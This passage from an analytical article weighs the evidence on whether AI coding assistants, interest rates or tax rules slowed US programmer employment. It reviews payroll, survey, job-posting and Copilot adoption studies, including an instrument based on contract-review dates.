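| Architecture and engineering | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | +47% | −14% |
| Business and financial | 3.1 | 1.9 | 2.7 | +39% | −15% |
| Office and administrative | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 | +22% | −3% |
| Construction | 11.8 | 8.4 | 8.8 | +5% | −25% |

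In the most exposed occupations, risk began rising in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release. Frank and colleagues conclude that generative AI may not be the root cause. They also warn researchers against treating November 2022 as a clean dividing line between the periods before and after AI.

The warning is sound, but their figures are less reassuring about programmers than about other exposed occupations. Risk for most white-collar groups returned to its pre-pandemic level or stayed below it, so the increase since 2022 was mostly a return to normal. Risk for computer and mathematical occupations ended 19 percent above its pre-pandemic level, the largest such increase of all 22 groups.

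The averages also give every state equal weight, so Wyoming counts as much as Texas. California reported no claimants in computer and mathematical occupations in 48 of the 70 months from January 2020, so the researchers left those months out. California and Washington, two centers of the software industry, are among the few states where risk in these occupations rose after ChatGPT's release.

The study's search for breaks is weaker evidence than it first appears. The study found a break in April 2022 in all five exposure groups, including the least exposed, so that date probably marks the end of the pandemic's effects on the whole labor market. The method also required at least 12 months between breaks, and the ones it found, in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022, are exactly 12 months apart, so the minimum spacing may have helped determine the dates.

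Only the three more exposed groups had another break, between April and June 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers describe it as a flattening or a decline, but it was probably a step up. The method detects changes in the average level, and average risk in all the highly exposed occupations was higher in 2023–25 than in 2022.

The researchers also tested the role of interest rates. Unemployment risk in exposed occupations appeared to rise strongly after ChatGPT in a regression where interest rates had the same effect on exposed and unexposed occupations. That rise disappeared when they allowed the effect to differ. The estimated risk in a fully exposed occupation is 66 percent lower than in an unexposed one when rates are at zero, but only 19 percent lower when rates are at 5 percent.

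This shows how easily a researcher could mistake the effect of interest rates for the effect of AI. It doesn't show that interest rates were the cause, because the two effects are almost impossible to separate in these data. Frank and colleagues point out that the Fed's rate was above 3 percent in only two months of the period before ChatGPT's release.

They found a similar pattern among recent graduates in millions of LinkedIn profiles. Even before ChatGPT, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were getting fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had. These graduates were also getting fewer well-paid jobs in general, which suggests a weak market for graduates rather than a problem specific to AI. However, the extra pay that graduates earned in more exposed first jobs shrank by about 70 percent after ChatGPT, as one would expect if AI had reduced demand for their work.

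None of this contradicts the Fed study's main result. People usually claim unemployment insurance after losing a job, but programmer employment mostly kept growing, only more slowly. Graduates who never get a first programming job normally can't claim, so they don't appear in these records. Unemployment risk could therefore stay flat after 2022 even if employers hired far fewer programmers than they otherwise would have.

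### Which causes remain plausible

Over-hiring explains much of the slump at software firms, but it does not explain well why programmers fell behind their colleagues, especially at banks and manufacturers. The tax rule probably eliminated some programming jobs, mostly at companies short of cash. It could account for most of a 3-point slowdown only if it did far more damage than even its opponents predicted.

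Higher interest rates are the strongest remaining alternative to AI as an explanation. The reply by Brynjolfsson and colleagues concerns exposed occupations in general, and the industry comparison can't show whether employers cancelled software projects but kept the rest of their staff. Rates rose at the right time to explain the fall in job advertisements, and because turnover is slow, the effect could have continued into 2024. For 2022 and most of 2023, interest rates are a better explanation than AI, though the tax rule may also have contributed.

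AI is a more plausible cause of the slowdown from 2024, when the tools were better and the pressure from the other causes had begun to ease. If cheaper borrowing and the restored tax deduction are enough for programmers' employment to catch up with their colleagues' in the coming years, much of the slowdown was probably not due to AI. If programmers keep falling behind, it will be much harder to blame interest rates and taxes.

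## Payroll records, official counts and job advertisements

Crane and Soto's estimate of a slowdown of 2 or 3 percentage points a year depends on a household survey that reaches fewer than 2,000 programmers a month. Payroll records, counts of single occupations and job advertisements, which cover many of the same workers, also show signs of a slowdown. But in the payroll records the weakness is mostly among people in their early twenties, who are too few to account for a slowdown of that size.

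### Payroll records from ADP

ADP, the largest US payroll provider, handles the pay of more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, economists at Stanford University, use a sample of its records that covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They keep only firms that were ADP customers in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, because a large employer's switch to another payroll company would otherwise look like a mass layoff. ADP matches more than 7,000 job titles to occupations. The economists then use the GPT-4 ranking to sort the occupations into five groups by AI exposure, and they sort the workers into six age groups.

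Researchers can use millions of payroll records to study groups that are too small for the household survey, such as people aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI. Employers provide the records, so workers don't have to describe their own jobs to an interviewer.

The main result in the November 2025 version of the paper came from a regression that compares jobs within the same firm. In simplified form, with a separate regression for each age group, it is

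E[y(f, q, t)] = exp(α(f, q) + β(f, t) + γ(q, t))

Here y is the number of workers in exposure group q at firm f in month t. The α terms account for each firm's usual mix of jobs. The β terms account for the firm's overall hiring, so a firm that cuts every group by 10 percent changes only β. The remaining term, γ, is the change in exposed jobs relative to the least exposed jobs at the same firm. This method is similar to Crane and Soto's comparison of programmers with their colleagues, but it uses individual firms instead of whole industries.

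Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that by September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent relative to the least exposed. The estimates for older workers were much smaller and not statistically significant. The paper's introduction gives the result for young workers as 15 log points, which is a decline of about 14 percent (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86). The 16 percent figure probably comes from inverting the ratio (e^0.15 ≈ 1.16), in which case it is the least exposed group's gain relative to the most exposed.

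The August 2026 version leads with a simpler comparison that has no firm-level controls. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it widened by 4 percentage points in eleven months. The 16 percent figure in the earlier version is not comparable with these.

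The within-firm estimates of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen are the version of their result that most resembles the Fed study, and they are now the less robust version. After the economists improved their data processing, these estimates still pointed in the same direction but became more sensitive to the choice of sample and method. In the summary of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists accept that this raises questions about how much of the gap AI caused and whether it extends beyond their sample.

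They found no widespread displacement. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent from November 2022 to June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent.

### From a 19 percent gap to a number of jobs

The 19 percent is a gap between two groups of young workers, and such a gap can grow without any fall in the total number of young people at work. Suppose that 100 of them work in exposed jobs and 100 in less exposed ones, and then ten graduates who would have become programmers or customer service agents become nurses or electricians instead. The groups now number 90 and 110. The exposed group is 18 percent smaller than the other, although 200 people still have jobs, because each of the ten graduates counts as both a loss to the exposed group and a gain to the other.

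The real figures are similar to this example. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9 percent, but that is still a poor result because employment in every older age group grew, by as much as 11 percent.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the rate at which young workers leave or lose exposed jobs has fallen since 2022, by at least as much as in the least exposed jobs. A Dallas Fed article cites the bank's economist Tyler Atkinson, who similarly attributes the fall in employment among under-25s to a low rate of finding jobs.

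Even if the entire gap in growth consisted of lost jobs, the loss would be just under 1 percent of all jobs in the sample. Exposed occupations employed 57 percent of the young workers in November 2022, so a 21-point difference in growth amounts to 12 percent of that age group's jobs, and the age group makes up 7.4 percent of the sample. Atkinson and Yamco, also at the Dallas Fed, calculated that the decline among young workers in the most exposed jobs could have raised total US unemployment by only 0.1 percentage points, even if all the affected workers had become unemployed.

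Software developers show the same split by age. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which publishes monthly updates of the ADP results, describes large declines among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among the rest. The total number of developers can still rise. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 of 1,000 developers are under 26. If the number of young developers falls by a quarter, to 60, and the number of older ones grows by 4 percent, from 920 to 957, the total rises to 1,017.

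The same arithmetic makes it hard to treat the ADP results as confirmation of the Fed study. In the ADP sample, people aged 22 to 25 hold only about 6 percent of exposed jobs. If the share among programmers is similar, a 19 percent gap in that age group would slow the growth of programmer employment by less than half a percentage point a year. Even if the share were twice as large, the slowdown would be under one point, compared with the 3.2 points that Crane and Soto estimated. For their figure to be right, employment of programmers over 25 must also have grown much more slowly than that of their colleagues. Modest declines among developers in the next-youngest age groups explain some of the difference, but the ADP records show no comparable gap for experienced workers in exposed jobs generally.

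The findings don't directly contradict each other, because most exposed workers are not programmers. When the economists excluded computer occupations, the result for young workers barely changed. That makes the software industry's slump a less likely explanation for the gap, but it also means the gap comes mostly from other occupations.

### How well the ADP sample represents the country

A sample of firms that stay with one payroll company for more than five years leaves out new firms and firms that closed. Employment in this sample grew 6.3 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the 3.1 percent growth in the official payroll survey. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues let firms enter and leave the sample, employment fell 3.7 percent. The sample also overrepresents large firms and has very few with under ten employees. A developer who leaves a bank for a start-up may therefore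 disappear from the records while still writing software.

Earlier ADP data on programmers differed sharply from the household survey. According to ADP Research, the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years before. In the household survey, programmer employment had grown by almost 5 percent a year for most of that time. Different definitions of a programmer can't easily explain a gap this large. Developer jobs may have moved to firms outside ADP's records. If so, the records are more reliable for developers' ages than for their total number.

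The economists compared their results with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey. From 2022 to 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP data. In the Census survey, the gap was 2.2 points, with a 95 percent range that includes zero. New population weights in the survey may explain part of the difference, but most of it arises in education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many programmers work, the two sources show similar gaps of 23.1 and 21.3 points.

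The size of the estimated decline also depends on how the economists handle missing job titles. About 30 percent of the workers have no title on record, and the economists fill in many of these from the same worker's earlier or later records. With this correction, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 12 percent from November 2022 to June 2026. Without it, employment fell by 8 percent.

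Education is a bigger problem for the claim that AI reduced young workers' employment. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. In a regression without controls, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell 18 points relative to the least exposed. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the fall is 9 points and only marginally significant. The economists reply that controlling for education may remove part of AI's effect, because language models are best at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. That is plausible, but the data can't separate the two explanations.

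Their strongest evidence for AI as the cause comes from how people use it. Using Claude conversations that Handa and colleagues had classified, they compared occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude with occupations where people mostly use it as a helper. Young workers' employment fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation increase in the first kind of use, but did not fall where Claude mostly helped. Interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

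### Computer programmers and software developers

The official figure that made headlines covers the narrow occupation of computer programmers. Rogelberg (2025), in *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted*, reported that their number had dropped to its lowest level since 1980. The household survey counted more than 300,000 programmers in 1980, more than 700,000 at the height of the dot-com boom, and about half that peak by early 2025. The twelve-month average had fallen by 27.5 percent since about 2023.

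Most of the decline from the peak came before ChatGPT. The narrow occupation of computer programmer had about 460,000 jobs in 2022, about a third below its peak. The decline then became much faster. Employment fell another 27.5 percent in two years, to about 330,000, which was almost as large a percentage drop as in the previous two decades. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, whom Rogelberg quotes, thought the accompanying rise in unemployment looked at least partly like an effect of AI. But with 330,000 programmers in the workforce, the unemployment survey includes only about 100 of them a month. Averaging over a year reduces the sampling error less than one might expect, because the survey returns to the same households.

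Software developers are a far larger occupation than computer programmers, with almost 2.2 million jobs in 2022. A 6 percent increase in software developer jobs would have offset the loss of about 125,000 computer programmer jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the two occupations to keep diverging, projecting that software developer jobs would grow 17 percent from 2023 to 2033 while computer programmer jobs would fall about 10 percent.

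This pattern has two possible explanations. Rogelberg describes developers as mostly planning software and programmers as writing it. If that is right, a tool that writes code would reduce demand for programmers and leave demand for developers unchanged, or even increase it. The other possibility is that employers have given many programmers some design work and the title of developer. This is fairly likely, since many developers write code anyway.

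The headline figure is therefore weak evidence of lost programming work. If all 125,000 jobs had disappeared, they would equal about 2 percent of the programmers in the Fed study and a quarter of its shortfall of roughly 500,000. If many of the workers only changed titles, the loss would be smaller.

### The figures for 2026

Crane and Soto's data end in January 2026. ADP figures show that young people's employment in exposed jobs has since remained below its level a year earlier. ADP Research reported that it was down 4.3 percent in the year to June 2026, and it was down 3 percent in the year to July, according to Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*. July was the 34th consecutive month with a year-over-year decline. Among workers of all ages, employment in highly exposed occupations fell by 0.2 percent in the year to June and rose by 0.1 percent in the year to July. In the least exposed occupations,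 it rose by 0.6 percent and 1.1 percent over the same periods.

A smaller decline in one month is not evidence that the trend is reversing, particularly because the sample of firms changes slightly with each monthly update. In its October update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab still described the decline among young workers in AI-exposed jobs as deepening, and saw faint signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34.

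The household survey shows a smaller difference between exposed and other workers. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, tracks unemployment by AI exposure. Since 2022 the rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. However, both figures leave out graduates who have never had a job, because the survey classifies unemployed people by the occupation of their last job.

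None of these series repeats Crane and Soto's comparison of programmers with their colleagues, so it is uncertain whether that slowdown has continued. The record number of software developers that Bessen reported for March 2026 could have occurred even if it had, because an occupation that grows by only 1 percent a year still sets a new record every year.

### Job advertisements on Indeed

Job advertisements give a more hopeful picture of 2026. Indeed publishes a daily index of software development advertisements, set to 100 on February 1, 2020. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025), software advertisements more than doubled by 2022, a bigger increase than in any other field, but by February 2025 they were about 35 percent below their pre-pandemic level. Advertisements for all jobs were still 10 percent above their pre-pandemic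 level.

The index stood at 66.0 on February 7, 2025, according to FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. It had lost about two thirds of its value since the peak. It barely moved for most of that year and was 67.4 in early December, according to FRED. It then rose to 71.0 by the end of February 2026 and 72.1 on May 1. In June it was about 72.5, or 27.5 percent below the pre-pandemic level, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research department.

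Meanwhile, the rest of the market weakened. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported that advertisements for all jobs in January 2026 were only 4.4 percent above the pre-pandemic level and 5.9 percent lower than a year before. By June they had fallen back to the pre-pandemic level. Software advertisements thus gained about a fifth relative to all advertisements between February 2025 and June 2026. But in mid-August, Poleg's *Software development job postings vs. all jobs* still described demand for software developers as substantially weaker than the market as a whole.

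Most of the rebound came after the last month in the Fed study. It fits the view that cheaper borrowing and the restored tax deduction would bring programming jobs back. But the tax change can't be the whole reason, because Indeed Hiring Lab found that software's share of advertisements had also been rising in most of the other large developed economies it analyzed, except Germany and France. Companies that want to build products with AI may also need more developers. Coding agents became much better over the same months, but the rebound is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were already replacing developers on a large scale.

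However, the number of advertisements can differ from the number of jobs, because an employer may fill several positions from one advertisement, or none. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more openings that they have less intention of filling. Such postings could account for some of the rebound, but the effect would have to be stronger in software than in other fields to explain why only software recovered.

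### The Dallas Fed's analysis of advertisements and graduates

In September 2026, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a broader study of job advertisements, *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*. Dodini and Smith used data from Lightcast, which collects advertisements from more than 220,000 job boards and company websites. They measured each occupation's exposure as the share of its tasks that AI can automate, based on actual use of Claude. They then compared more and less exposed occupations within the same industry in Texas, before and after ChatGPT's release.

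For every 10 percentage points of additional exposure, job advertisements had fallen by 5 percent by the end of 2023 and by about 8 percent by early 2025. Results for the whole United States were similar. Firms that existed before ChatGPT cut their advertisements by about as much, so the decline doesn't come mainly from new companies that need fewer people.

Ten percentage points is a large difference in exposure, since AI can automate only about 5 percent of a medical records technician's tasks, and the average across advertised jobs seems to be about 4 percent. Because average exposure is low, the effect on the whole market is also small. Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced total online job advertisements in Texas by 1.8 percent in 2024 and 2.6 percent in 2025. The effect on software development jobs should be well above average because they are among the most exposed.

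The occupation-level estimates run only to early 2025, when software advertisements were near their low point, and they also cover clerical workers, editors and many other occupations that may not have recovered. This may explain why they seem to conflict with the rebound on Indeed. Like Crane and Soto's comparison, the estimates can't rule out other causes, such as interest rates, that may have hit some jobs in an industry harder than others.

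Fewer than half of the advertisements in the data explicitly ask for more than two years of experience, so a decline in advertising most affects people looking for a first job. Smith (2026) concludes in a follow-up, *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, that generative AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people. The evidence includes administrative records from Texas. Dodini and Smith say these records suggest that AI has affected the employment and earnings of recent graduates. Some current students have also changed what they study.

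*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found an initial decline of 5 percentage points in employment and 13 percent in earnings among new US graduates from the most AI-exposed college majors, partly because more of them went to work in lower-paying sectors.

Unemployment figures can easily miss this kind of harm, since a graduate who wanted to be a developer but works in a shop counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at the household survey for June, July and August 2026. They found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who want a job but aren't looking for one added nearly 2 percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not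 rise significantly in 2026 either. The two findings are compatible if AI has mostly changed which jobs graduates get, and if the harm is limited to certain majors.

The table puts the main results next to the Fed study's estimate.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane and Soto | Programmers of all ages, household survey | January 2015 to January 2026 | Growth slowed by about 3 points a year relative to colleagues |
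| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs, ADP records | November 2022 to June 2026 | 19 percent below the level if they had kept pace with less exposed jobs |
| Richardson | Workers of all ages in highly exposed jobs, ADP records | Year to July 2026 | Up 0.1 percent |
| Rogelberg | Computer programmers (narrow occupation), household survey | About 2023 to early 2025 | Down 27.5 percent |
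| SIEPR | Unemployment rate in the most exposed fifth of occupations | 2022 to 2026 | Up 0.77 points, against 0.85 in the least exposed fifth |
| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployment among recent graduates | Summer 2026 | No significant rise |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | Software development advertisements | February 2020 to June 2026 | Down 27.5 percent, but recovering |
| Dodini and Smith | Online advertisements in Texas | ChatGPT's release to early 2025 | Down about 8 percent per 10 points of exposure |

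## Hiring at firms that adopted coding assistants

Neither Crane and Soto nor the payroll studies used data on which employers had bought AI tools. Such data can separate the effect of coding assistants from that of higher interest rates, because firms with and without the tools face the same interest rates and tax code in any given month. If higher rates made companies drop software projects in 2023, programmer hiring should have slowed at both groups of firms, but if the assistants were responsible, it should have slowed mainly at the firms that used them.

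### Adopters were already growing faster

The simplest approach is to compare firms that bought an assistant with firms that didn't. In *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues (2026) used LinkedIn and GitHub data and found that adopting Copilot was associated with a 3 to 5 percent higher monthly probability of hiring software engineers, mostly because of entry-level hires. Taken at face value, this means Copilot is good for junior programmers.

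However, the firms that bought Copilot were already larger and growing faster than the others before they bought it. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, followed 5,414 companies, 62 percent of which had bought the business version of Copilot by June 2025. In September 2022, before it went on sale, the future adopters had 10,754 employees on average, compared with 4,218 at the other firms. Their workforces had grown by 10.5 percent over the previous year, compared with 5.4 percent at the others. An expanding company can hire people and buy new tools without either causing the other.

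Raymond and Dillon ran the simple comparison themselves to show how badly it can mislead. A researcher could use the same firms and months to conclude that AI either reduces or increases technical employment. Relative to non-adopters, adopters' technical hiring fell by about 10 percent after November 2022, but their technical workforce grew by about 7 percent. Both results come from the boom of 2021, when the future adopters hired especially fast. Their hiring then dropped from an unusually high level, while most of the people they had hired stayed.

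### Contract reviews as a natural experiment

Raymond, an economist at MIT, and Dillon, an economist at Microsoft Research, used firms' purchasing calendars, which led some firms to adopt Copilot earlier than others for reasons unrelated to hiring.

All 5,414 firms were already customers of GitHub Enterprise, a non-AI service that companies use to store their code and check changes to it. About once a year, each customer meets GitHub's sales staff for a scheduled contract review. At large companies, the legal, security and purchasing departments usually have to approve new software before developers can install it. The review already brings these departments together, so adding Copilot is much easier then than at other times.

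The business version of Copilot came out in January 2023. For each firm, the two economists used the next review date that GitHub had on record in December 2022. A firm with a February review therefore had an early chance to buy Copilot, while a similar firm with an October review had to wait or start a separate purchase.

For each month, the economists compared firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting, to estimate how the review affected Copilot adoption and hiring. Four quarters after the review, reviewed firms were 21.5 percentage points more likely to have Copilot. Hiring was 0.073 log points, or about 7 percent, lower at reviewed firms.

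That 7 percent is an average over all reviewed firms, including those that never bought Copilot and those that would have bought it anyway. The review shouldn't have changed hiring at either of these. The whole drop must then come from the roughly one firm in five that bought Copilot because of its review, so the effect at those firms is about five times as large:

−0.073 / 0.215 ≈ −0.34

A change of −0.34 log points is a fall of 29 percent, because e^−0.34 ≈ 0.71. In an example with round numbers, reviews lead 20 of 100 equal-sized firms to adopt coding assistants, and total hiring falls by 6 percent. If the other 80 firms hire as many people as before, the 20 adopters must have cut their hiring by 30 percent.

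Economists call a date used in this way an instrument. It must change adoption and must not affect hiring in any other way.

### The results for hiring

The employment data come from Revelio Labs, which compiles LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. Raymond and Dillon counted eight kinds of job as technical, including software, cybersecurity and hardware design engineers. The firms employ 1.6 million of these workers in the United States, which Raymond and Dillon estimate is 38 percent of US programmers. Their count of US programmers differs from Crane and Soto's, and includes IT managers and systems analysts.

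The table converts their main results from log points to percentages. The first column of figures gives the average effect of reaching a review across all reviewed firms. The second gives the implied effect at firms that adopted because of the review, and the third gives the 95 percent range for that effect.

| Four quarters after the review | All reviewed firms | Firms the review led to adopt | 95 percent range |
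|---|---|---|---|
| All technical hires | −7 | −29 | −61 to +9 |
| Junior software engineers hired | −10 | −40 | −72 to +1 |
| Experienced software engineers hired | −3 | −15 | −56 to +64 |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers hired | +5 | +24 | −22 to +122 |
| Departures of technical workers | +3 | +17 | −28 to +89 |

Before Copilot, the average firm hired about 55 technical workers a quarter, so a 29 percent fall brings that down to 39. Technical job advertisements also fell by about 14 percent after a review, though this estimate is only marginally significant. Employers took no longer to fill the jobs they did advertise. Together, these results suggest that employers wanted fewer workers rather than had trouble finding them.

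Raymond and Dillon found no significant rise in departures, which include both layoffs and resignations. They estimated a 1.6 percent fall in the number of technical workers after a year, which is too small for the data to distinguish from zero but close to what the drop in hiring would produce. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month. With 7.6 percent fewer hires, their monthly estimate for reviewed firms, it would have about 16 fewer technical workers after a year, or 2 percent of its technical staff. If hiring stayed that low, the gap would become detectable after about two years.

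### Junior coders and other technical workers

The decline was mostly in junior jobs that consist largely of coding. To measure how much coding each role involves, the economists used an AI model to analyze descriptions of jobs that people started between 2018 and 2022, without giving it the job titles. Coding made up 47 percent of the described duties for software engineers, but 7 percent for systems engineers and 5 percent for design engineers.

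Junior hiring fell in the four roles with the most coding and rose in the other four, though most of the separate estimates are imprecise. When the economists pooled the roles, the difference between junior and experienced hiring in this pattern was clearly significant, which makes it the firmest result in the paper. Code-heavy roles made up 72 percent of junior technical hires before Copilot, and the economists estimate that adoption reduces this share to 52 percent.

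Firms hired about as many experienced software engineers as before, but new hires after a review had on average 1.3 more years since their bachelor's degree, and the share with a graduate degree was 4.7 percentage points higher.

Firms that adopted coding assistants did not hire more beginners, although experiments often find that AI helps beginners most. Raymond and Dillon suggest that this is because a junior programmer's work consists largely of well-defined tasks, which an experienced engineer can now do with Copilot instead of handing them to a colleague. An experienced engineer also designs systems and takes responsibility for them, work that is harder to separate from the coding.

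"Junior" here means the two lowest of Revelio's seven seniority levels, a far larger group than the 22- to 25-year-olds who account for most of the gap in payroll data. The average junior software engineer at these firms was 4.8 years past a bachelor's degree. Juniors made up 57 percent of hires in code-heavy roles, so a cut in junior hiring could noticeably slow the growth of programmer employment, although the payroll records show only modest declines among developers just over 25.

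The economists also checked whether firms had moved work abroad, since that would produce the same gap in Crane and Soto's comparison as AI would. More than half of the firms employed technical workers in India. After a review, technical hiring fell by an estimated 6 percent in India and 3 percent in the firms' home countries, so there is no sign of a shift to India. But the margin of error for India is more than 30 percent in either direction, and the test doesn't cover work that firms may have sent abroad for reasons other than Copilot.

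### How firm the 29 percent is

The 95 percent range for the main estimate runs from a fall of 61 percent to a rise of 9 percent, so it includes the possibility of no effect. The paper's abstract reports the 29 percent figure without this range. The evidence is somewhat better than the range suggests, because the monthly data show a statistically significant fall in hiring at reviewed firms after a year, and the pattern across junior jobs is even stronger. The evidence that Copilot reduced hiring is good, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

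The comparison group is also a problem. Reviews usually take place once a year, so most firms must have had theirs by the end of 2023. The estimates for a full year after the review therefore depend on firms first reviewed in 2024 or later. There were probably few of these firms, and their contracts were unusual.

Reviews might also coincide with yearly budget decisions, which could reduce hiring even without Copilot. Raymond and Dillon tested this by moving every review date back a year, to before the product existed. They found no significant effect, but the test had to end two quarters after the pretend review, and the real decline appeared mainly in the third and fourth quarters. At two quarters, the estimated fall in hiring was about 3 percent for the pretend reviews and about 5 percent for the real ones, and neither is statistically significant. The test would probably have missed a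 budget cycle that took longer to affect hiring.

Two other checks are more convincing. A general budget cut would also have reduced hiring of accountants, but their hiring did not fall after the real reviews. Hiring of junior software engineers did not fall after the pretend reviews. For a yearly budget round to explain the results, it would also have to reduce hiring of junior coders but not of junior systems engineers, and it is hard to see why it would.

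The results may not apply to firms unlike those in the sample, which had 8,284 employees and were 47 years old on average, and were all headquartered in the Americas or Europe. A start-up, for example, might respond to cheaper coding by taking on more work and hiring more programmers. The regressions also weight every firm equally, so if the largest employers reacted differently, the average effect across firms would not match the effect on the average programmer.

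The data end in June 2025, and the main estimates cover roughly the first year after reviews held in 2023, so they mostly predate coding agents.

Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and Raymond acknowledges a fellowship from Microsoft Research. It isn't obvious which result would suit Microsoft, since customers may like a tool that saves on hiring while the public may not. Replication is a more practical concern, because the contract records belong to GitHub and outsiders would presumably need its cooperation to repeat the study.

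### Copilot's share of the hiring slump

Technical hiring at these firms began to fall in March 2022, ten months before the business version of Copilot came out. It also fell at firms that never adopted Copilot during the study, from a monthly rate of 2.7 percent in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024.

Across the sample, the average firm made 16.1 fewer technical hires a quarter in 2024 than in 2022, a drop of 29 percent. It is a coincidence that this equals the estimated effect of Copilot. Raymond and Dillon calculated Copilot's share of the drop under three assumptions. The last column of the table converts the lost hires into growth in technical employment by multiplying them by four and dividing by the average of 823 technical workers.

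| Assumption | Lost hires per firm and quarter | Share of the drop (percent) | Lost growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm lost only what the average reviewed firm lost | 1.7 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Only firms that adopted because of a review cut hiring | 3.1 | 19 | 1.5 |
| All adopters cut hiring by the same percentage | 8.1 | 51 | 3.9 |

They conclude that wider conditions in the market for technical workers explain at least half of the drop. This reading is reasonable, but the third row isn't an upper limit, because firms that bought Copilot early, without waiting for a review, may have cut hiring either more or less than the others. The uncertainty in the original estimate also applies to all three figures.

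Coding assistants are very unlikely to account for all of Crane and Soto's 3 points. A squeeze that affected technical workers at every firm would remain in their estimate, and firms without Copilot also cut hiring by a third. Simply halving the 3 points would be wrong, however, because the drop in hiring includes the slump in whole industries, which their comparison with colleagues was meant to remove. AI could therefore account for a larger share of what is left.

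Two rough calculations suggest how large the effect might be. If Copilot also accounts for 10 to 51 percent of the slowdown in the Fed study, and the true slowdown is about 2.5 points a year, Copilot explains 0.3 to 1.3 points a year. The second calculation uses the lost growth in the table. These firms employ 38 percent of US programmers, so if nothing changed at other employers, national growth would be 0.3 to 1.5 points a year lower.

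The second range would be too high if the programmers these firms didn't hire found programming jobs elsewhere, and too low if other employers adopted similar tools. Neither calculation includes coding agents or programmers' private use of ChatGPT. Still, both suggest that coding assistants caused part of the slowdown up to 2024, but probably not most of it.

The effect on hiring also overlaps in time with the widening of the gap in Crane and Soto's chart. It appeared about five months after a review and grew over the following months, which places most of it between late 2023 and the end of 2024.

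### Firms that advertised for AI specialists

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, studied a much broader group of employers. The latest version of the paper, from May 2026, also uses Revelio data and covers about 281,000 US firms and workers of all kinds. They had no purchasing records, so they counted a firm as an adopter if it had ever advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. They used an AI model to find these advertisements among almost 200 million. By March 2025 they had identified 10,433 adopters, which made up 3.7 percent of the firms but had 16 percent of the jobs.

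Until the end of 2022, junior employment at firms that adopted coding assistants moved in parallel with junior employment at other firms. Over the next six quarters, it fell about 9 percent behind, while senior employment at adopters kept growing faster than at other firms. Within the adopters, employment in the junior jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 7 percent relative to the least exposed ones.

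As in the Copilot study, the decline came from reduced hiring. Adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter than they otherwise would have, and slightly fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the fall in hiring as about 80 percent, but they seem to have divided it by the average for all firms, which was 5.1 junior hires a quarter. Adopters are much larger and hired roughly 15 juniors a quarter, so the fall at these firms was closer to 25 percent.

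This study has no equivalent of the contract reviews. Firms that advertise for AI specialists chose to do so, and more than half of them are in the information or professional services sectors, where the slump was worst. To account for this, Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and allowed each sector a separate trend for each group. They also found that adopters had not reacted more strongly than other firms to unexpected interest-rate changes between 2015 and 2021. This is useful evidence, but rates rose far more in 2022 and 2023 than in those years.

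The timing is harder to explain. Junior employment at adopters began to fall behind in the first quarter of 2023, when more than nine in ten of these firms had not yet advertised for an AI specialist. The researchers suggest that firms stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon. But in a second comparison, which measured time from each firm's first such advertisement, the decline began only about two quarters afterward. If most adopters had cut back in anticipation, the decline should have begun before the advertisement. The first advertisement may not reliably show when a firm began using AI, or something else may have reduced junior employment at these firms in early 2023.

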